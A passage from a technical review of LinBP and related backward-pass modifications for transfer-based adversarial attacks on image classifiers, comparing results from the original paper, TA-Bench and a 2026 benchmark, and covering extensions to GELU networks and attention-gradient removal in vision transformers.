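| 10 | 0.1 | standard | 93.25% | 90.76% | 87.53% | 98.87% |
| 10 | 0.1 | LinBP | 100.00% | 99.72% | 99.81% | 100.0% |

The two budgets give identical results after five steps because five steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 10/255, or 0.039, which is within both budgets. The table therefore covers fewer distinct attacks than it appears to.

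LinBP leads in every setting. After five steps, the gain is 23 to 26 points on three of the networks and 8 points on MobileNetV2, which is easy to fool even without LinBP. At a budget of 0.05, LinBP does about as well in five steps as the standard gradient does in ten, finishing ahead on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 and 0.4 points behind on DenseNet-161.

With 500 steps, both methods reached a 100% success rate. The advantage in these tests is speed, since an attacker who runs more iterations gets the same success rate with the true gradient. Speed may still matter to someone attacking a very large number of images. But because both success rates are 100%, they can't be used to tell whether one method reaches a higher loss or could succeed with a smaller perturbation. Comparing the final losses, or the smallest perturbation that fools each network, would be more informative.

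The baseline may also be weaker than standard I-FGSM. Li and colleagues report normalising the gradient steps by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which means dividing by the largest absolute entry, whereas I-FGSM normally takes the sign. If they divided without taking the sign, only the pixel with the largest derivative moved by the full 2/255 at each step, and most pixels moved much less. This would explain why five steps with the standard gradient fooled VGG-16 only 71.37% of the time. Guo and colleagues' FGSM had reached 66.68% on VGG-19 in one step, with a smaller total change per pixel. The networks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

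The distinction affects how fair the test is. Dividing by the largest entry makes the gradient's overall length irrelevant, as Li and colleagues point out, but it favors gradients whose entries are more equal in size, which then move the image further. This effect was small in their simulation, where LinBP's steps were still about 3% longer after the division, judging by the ratios of 1.65 and 1.60. They do not report the corresponding figures for the trained networks.

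The experiments compare LinBP only with I-FGSM, although the background section also mentions PGD, DeepFool and C&W's attack, all common in white-box tests. The experiments also do not vary the step size, and the standard gradient might match LinBP within ten steps if the steps were larger. The paper does not state the start layer or whether the attacks on ResNet-50 rescaled the residual branches, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

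A more useful test would use networks trained to resist attacks. Almost any iterated attack eventually defeats an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at these budgets, so a stronger attack changes little. On a network trained to resist attacks, a weak attack leaves many images correctly classified and makes the defence look better than it is. If LinBP found adversarial examples on such networks that PGD missed after many steps and several random starts, it would help test defences.

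### Related changes to the ReLU derivative

ADV-ReLU, a method from 2020, also changes how white-box attacks differentiate a ReLU. It addresses two faults, "wrong blocking" and "over transmission". Judging by their names, wrong blocking occurs when an inactive unit blocks the gradient although the coming step would switch it on, and over transmission occurs when an active unit passes the gradient back although the step would switch it off. Both faults make the change in loss predicted by the gradient differ from the actual change, so attacks need larger perturbations than necessary.

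If that reading is right, LinBP addresses only half of the problem, because it lets gradients through inactive units but leaves the derivative of active units at 1. ADV-ReLU's diagnosis also matches the earlier two-pixel example, and it explains LinBP's large gain with FGSM better than the convergence theorem does. Li and colleagues do not compare LinBP with ADV-ReLU, so it is unclear which change helps more.

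Further evidence comes from activation maximisation, which searches for an input that most strongly activates a chosen part of a network, usually to visualise what that part detects. Like a white-box attack, it adjusts the input of a network whose weights are known. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) describes an activation maximisation method called ProxyGrad, which keeps the ReLU in the forward pass but uses the derivative of LeakyReLU in the backward pass. That derivative is 1 for positive inputs and a small positive number for negative ones. With this change, the search escaped poor local optima and reached higher activations.

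ProxyGrad's result goes beyond the speed-up on CIFAR-10, because the search ended at a better point. ProxyGrad passes much less gradient back through inactive units than LinBP does, so a small leak is enough. This agrees with the transfer experiments of Wang, Tong and He, in which replacing half the zeros in the ReLU derivative worked as well as replacing all of them.

### Training weights with the same rule

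LinBP can also be used to compute gradients for a network's weights. A layer's update combines its activations from the forward pass with the vector passed back from the layers above, and LinBP leaves the masks out of that vector. Theorem 2 of Li and colleagues covers the simplest case, a single ReLU unit learning to imitate another with weights $w^\star$. For small learning rates, LinBP again gets at least as close to the target on average as standard backpropagation does in the same number of steps. This case is unusually favourable because the LinBP vector for a single unit is the exact gradient of a convex function. In simulations, the advantage was clearest early on, when the LinBP gradient was about 2.2 times as long as the standard one. The advantage shrank a great deal when both gradients were given the same length, so most of the speed-up probably comes from what is in effect a higher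 learning rate.

Tests on real networks gave similar results. Two small networks trained on handwritten digits, and ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10, all learned faster at first with LinBP, but by the end of 100 epochs the CIFAR-10 networks performed about as well as those trained normally. With normalised gradients, LinBP did no better than standard training. At ten times the original learning rate, LeNet-5, one of the small networks, converged with the standard gradient but not with LinBP. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 also failed to converge with LinBP at a fairly high learning rate of 0.005. Li and colleagues fixed the random seed in these experiments, which makes each pair of runs comparable but doesn't show how much the results vary.

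They also tried LinBP in adversarial training, on a MobileNetV2 with PGD examples at a budget of 8/255. Using it for the weight updates made the network more accurate on adversarial examples built with the standard gradient. Using it to build the training examples as well helped slightly more in the later epochs. The test covers only one network and a five-step attack, and it does not measure whether the gain holds against adversarial examples built with LinBP.

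Substitute derivatives are easier to justify in training spiking networks, whose units either fire or stay silent. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* explains that ordinary backpropagation does not work there because firing is not differentiable, so training replaces its derivative with a smooth one. A ReLU network already has a usable gradient, so a substitute is worth adopting only if it beats well-tuned standard backpropagation. The training experiments with LinBP compare it with standard backpropagation at equal learning rates, without tuning each separately.

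## Later comparisons, and networks without ReLUs

Most of the figures for LinBP so far come from papers that propose an attack, each with its own choice of competing attacks, victim models and budgets. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) criticises the field for lacking systematic evaluation. Two benchmarks have tested LinBP alongside many other attacks under the same settings.

The first is TA-Bench, from *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Its four authors include all three inventors of LinBP. The second is from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also devised BPA. Neither team is neutral, but LinBP ranks lower in TA-Bench than in the original LinBP paper, so favouritism is unlikely to explain its ranking there.

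| | TA-Bench | Wang, Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 5,000 from ImageNet | 1,000 from an ImageNet-compatible set |
| Source networks for LinBP | ten | ResNet-50 |
| Victims | the other nine, and 15 more in a separate test | three convolutional networks, four vision transformers, five defences |
| Budget | 8/255 and 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps | 100 | 10 |
| Base attack | I-FGSM, or a combination of five techniques | MI-FGSM |

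TA-Bench publishes the victims' accuracy on the adversarial examples. The victims classified all the test images correctly before the attack, so the success rates given here for the nine main victims are 100% minus that accuracy.

### Rankings with a ResNet-50 as the source

In TA-Bench, I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 has an average success rate of 12.21% at a budget of 8/255. LinBP nearly doubles this to 24.16%, but ranks seventh among the ten methods that change how the attack computes its gradient. The best of the ten, FIA, reaches 31.52% by suppressing the hidden features that matter most to the classification. SGM (27.44%) and ILA (25.24%) also beat LinBP, although both did worse than it in 2020. Three of the four methods that change the source network's weights do better still, including RFA, which uses a source network trained on adversarial examples and reaches 52.51%. The fourth, LGV, beats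 LinBP by only a percentage point.

In the 2026 benchmark, the order depends on the type of victim. These are averages of the published success rates, leaving out the source network:

| Method | Convolutional victims | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, standard gradient | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| SGM | 64.9% | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| LinBP | 72.1% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| BPA | 92.1% | 58.0% | 51.9% |
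| DRA | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% |

DRA fine-tunes the source network. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image. OPS has the highest average in the benchmark, 91.2%, compared with 46.6% for LinBP and 38.3% for plain MI-FGSM (these averages include the source network). However, OPS also uses more computation, because the benchmark fixes the number of attack steps but not the number of gradients computed.

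LinBP ties for 14th among the 17 attacks that modify a convolutional source network or its backward pass. Three of the attacks above it lead by less than two points, while BPA leads by about 20.

### How the settings change the ranking

The choice of victims alone can change whether LinBP or SGM performs better. LinBP leads SGM by seven points on convolutional victims but trails it by three on transformers. Guo and colleagues used only convolutional victims in 2020, while five of the nine victims attacked from the ResNet-50 in TA-Bench are transformers or MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. This difference may be why SGM overtook LinBP. Li and colleagues warn that testing only on older networks such as ResNet and Inception would lead to different conclusions.

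When TA-Bench doubles the budget to 16/255, LinBP's gain over I-FGSM on the ResNet-50 grows from 12 to 26 points. At that budget, LinBP beats ILA by 49.00% to 46.48%, but the best gradient method, NAA, reaches 69.59%.

The choice of base attack matters even more. At every step, TA-Bench's stronger base attack, UN-DP-DI²-TI-PI-FGSM, adds uniform noise to the input, drops a random half of the perturbation's patches, resizes and pads the image, and shifts it by up to three pixels. It also uses momentum. At 16/255 this attack reaches 84.70% from the ResNet-50 with the standard gradient and 84.61% with LinBP, so LinBP's 26-point advantage disappears. SGM still adds almost three points.

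The smaller gains that Wang, Tong and He found with VMI-FGSM may have the same cause: random changes to the input already switch on some of the units that are off at the original image. Li and colleagues' tuning of LinBP's start layer fits this explanation. They chose the layer on 500 separate images, and for all three source networks with ReLUs, the best start was later with the stronger base attack, which means that LinBP ignored fewer masks.

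TA-Bench also includes three victim models trained to resist attacks. With I-FGSM on the ResNet-50 at 8/255, their average accuracy is 95.57% with the standard gradient and 95.33% with LinBP, so LinBP barely improves the attack against them. DRA lowers their accuracy to 91.35%.

### Transformers as victims

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and represent each one as a list of numbers called a token. In the 2026 benchmark, LinBP improves transfer from the ResNet-50 to some of these networks much more than to others:

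| Victim | MI-FGSM | With LinBP |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| ViT | 14.5% | 18.9% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 22.7% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 37.2% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 44.0% |

Among the transformers, LinBP gains the most against Visformer, which also uses convolutions. This suggests that LinBP mainly strengthens effects that convolutional networks share, but four networks are too few to establish that. Adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 can transfer to transformers, since OPS succeeds on ViT 90.6% of the time.

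TA-Bench doesn't give LinBP results for each victim model, but it does for SGM with the stronger base attack. At 8/255, SGM examples from the ResNet-50 reduce VGG-19's accuracy to 2.72%, while the four transformers retain accuracies between 36.82% and 48.32%. Examples from ViT-B, a transformer, reduce the accuracy of the five convolutional victims to between 28.32% and 37.24%.

### The rule without a ReLU

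Many newer networks use GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. Both are smooth functions without a range of inputs where the derivative is exactly zero. For GELU,

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}'(z) = \Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z),$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$ and $\varphi$ is its density. At an input of −0.5, the derivative is 0.13 for GELU and 0.26 for SiLU. At −3 it is −0.01 and −0.09.

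In networks without ReLUs, the standard backward pass multiplies the gradient by a diagonal matrix of the activation function's derivatives instead of a mask of ones and zeros. The natural extension of LinBP replaces that matrix with the identity, as LinBP does for a ReLU.

There is less reason to expect this to help, though, because the standard gradient already includes some of the contribution from units just below zero. In a SiLU network, it uses the same derivative that BPA substitutes for the ReLU's. LinBP also raises the weight of units far below zero from almost 0 to 1, although a small perturbation is unlikely to switch them on.

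TA-Bench ran LinBP on seven source networks with smooth activations. The TA-Bench paper lists the start layer for each network but does not specify which derivative LinBP replaced in these networks, or whether it also changed the backward pass through attention. The table gives average success rates at 16/255. The first three networks in the table use ReLUs, and the "combined" columns refer to the stronger base attack.

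| Source network | I-FGSM, standard | I-FGSM, LinBP | Combined, standard | Combined, LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.01% | 49.00% | 84.70% | 84.61% |
| VGG-19 | 19.07% | 30.31% | 74.10% | 75.14% |
| Inception v3 | 11.17% | 18.63% | 65.14% | 38.87% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 9.04% | 6.44% | 65.22% | 23.95% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 22.66% | 22.74% | 81.13% | 94.65% |
| ViT-B | 17.79% | 15.68% | 86.84% | 82.45% |
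| DeiT-B | 19.54% | 17.97% | 79.32% | 79.45% |
| BEiT-B | 19.44% | 15.26% | 85.88% | 76.94% |
| Swin-B | 10.82% | 9.64% | 72.34% | 49.26% |
| Mixer-B | 10.39% | 10.42% | 78.01% | 35.83% |

With I-FGSM, LinBP helps on every ReLU network, but it never helps by more than 0.1 points on the others. At 8/255, LinBP improves transfer from all three ReLU networks and worsens it from all seven smooth ones, by 0.7 to 3.1 points.

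With the stronger base attack, the results depend less clearly on whether the source network has ReLUs. LinBP greatly lowers the success rate from EfficientNetV2-M and Mixer-B, but also from Inception v3, which has ReLUs. From ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with GELUs, it raises the success rate by 13.5 points. At 8/255 it reaches 81.19% from this source, just behind the best result of any attack in TA-Bench's main comparison (81.39%). On the 15 additional victims it is the best of the gradient methods, lowering their average accuracy to 30.81%, compared with 42.48% for the standard gradient.

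A large gain can therefore still occur with smooth activations. Li and colleagues do not explain why ConvNeXt-B is different. Its start layer is the same with both base attacks.

The range of start layers they tried may account for some of the losses. The latest possible start gives the standard gradient, so a search that included it should not have settled on a setting 42 points worse than the standard gradient, as happened on Mixer-B. An attacker could avoid such losses by including the standard gradient among the candidates.

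### Leaving attention out of the backward pass

Transformers also have a second source of nonlinearity, self-attention, which lets each token take in information from the others. Let $Z$ be the matrix of tokens, with one row per token. In a simplified form with a single attention head, the layer computes

$$O = A(Z)\,Z\,W_V, \qquad A(Z) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(ZW_Q)(ZW_K)^T}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

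where the $W$ matrices hold learned weights, $d_h$ is the width of the head, and each row of $A$ contains positive attention weights that sum to 1. A small change $dZ$ changes the output in two ways:

$$dO = A\,(dZ)\,W_V + (dA)\,Z\,W_V.$$

The first term changes the values that the layer mixes, and the second changes their proportions. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced the Pay No Attention (PNA) attack, which drops the second term by setting $\partial A/\partial Z = 0$ and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

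In an invented example, two tokens are the single numbers 2 and 0, all the learned weights are 1, and the scaling factor is 1. The first token puts 98% of its attention on itself. The full gradient of its output is $(1.12, -0.05)$, and the PNA gradient is $(0.98, 0.02)$. The two gradients have similar lengths but opposite signs for the second token, which matters for a sign-based attack.

Like LinBP, PNA changes only the backward pass, but it keeps more information about the image. It treats the attention weights $A$ as constants, using their values from the forward pass. Standard backpropagation treats ReLU masks the same way, whereas LinBP discards them. A closer counterpart to LinBP would replace $A$ with a matrix that does not depend on the image, but neither benchmark tests such a rule.

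The PNA paper argues that attacks that use attention gradients exploit properties specific to one network. Consistent with this, Wang, Mo and colleagues found that on ViT-B, removing the gradient through the whole self-attention module improved transfer more than removing the gradient through the feed-forward (MLP) module. Removing the whole self-attention gradient goes further than PNA, because it also removes the gradient through the values and leaves only the skip connection.

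*Give Me Your Attention* (2022) reports that the softmax often makes the gradient through the attention weights much smaller than the gradient through the values. PNA therefore seems to have little to remove, but even a small term can determine the gradient's sign where the gradient through the values is also small, as in the example.

TA-Bench allows a direct comparison of PNA and LinBP. The table gives the change in average success rate at 16/255 relative to the standard gradient, in percentage points.

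| Source network | LinBP, I-FGSM | PNA, I-FGSM | LinBP, combined | PNA, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | −2.1 | +5.9 | −4.4 | +2.8 |
| DeiT-B | −1.6 | +8.8 | +0.1 | +16.1 |
| BEiT-B | −4.2 | +4.1 | −8.9 | +4.9 |
| Swin-B | −1.2 | +3.5 | −23.1 | +17.4 |

PNA helps in all eight comparisons, while LinBP gives no clear gain in any of them. PNA's advantage is less consistent on the 15 additional victims. With the stronger base attack at 8/255, PNA transfers better than the standard gradient from DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B, but about two points worse from ViT-B.

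The 2026 benchmark combines PNA with a technique that perturbs only a random selection of patches at each step. With ViT as the source model, this attack has an average success rate of 53.6%. The benchmark has no result for plain MI-FGSM with the same source model, so it does not show how much PNA contributed. Two later attacks, TGR and ATT, adjust the gradients inside the transformer without completely removing those that pass through attention. They reach 61.7% and 63.9%.

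Wang, Ge and colleagues did not run LinBP on a transformer, and neither benchmark combines it with PNA. It is therefore unknown whether LinBP would help in a transformer's feed-forward modules once PNA has removed the attention gradient.
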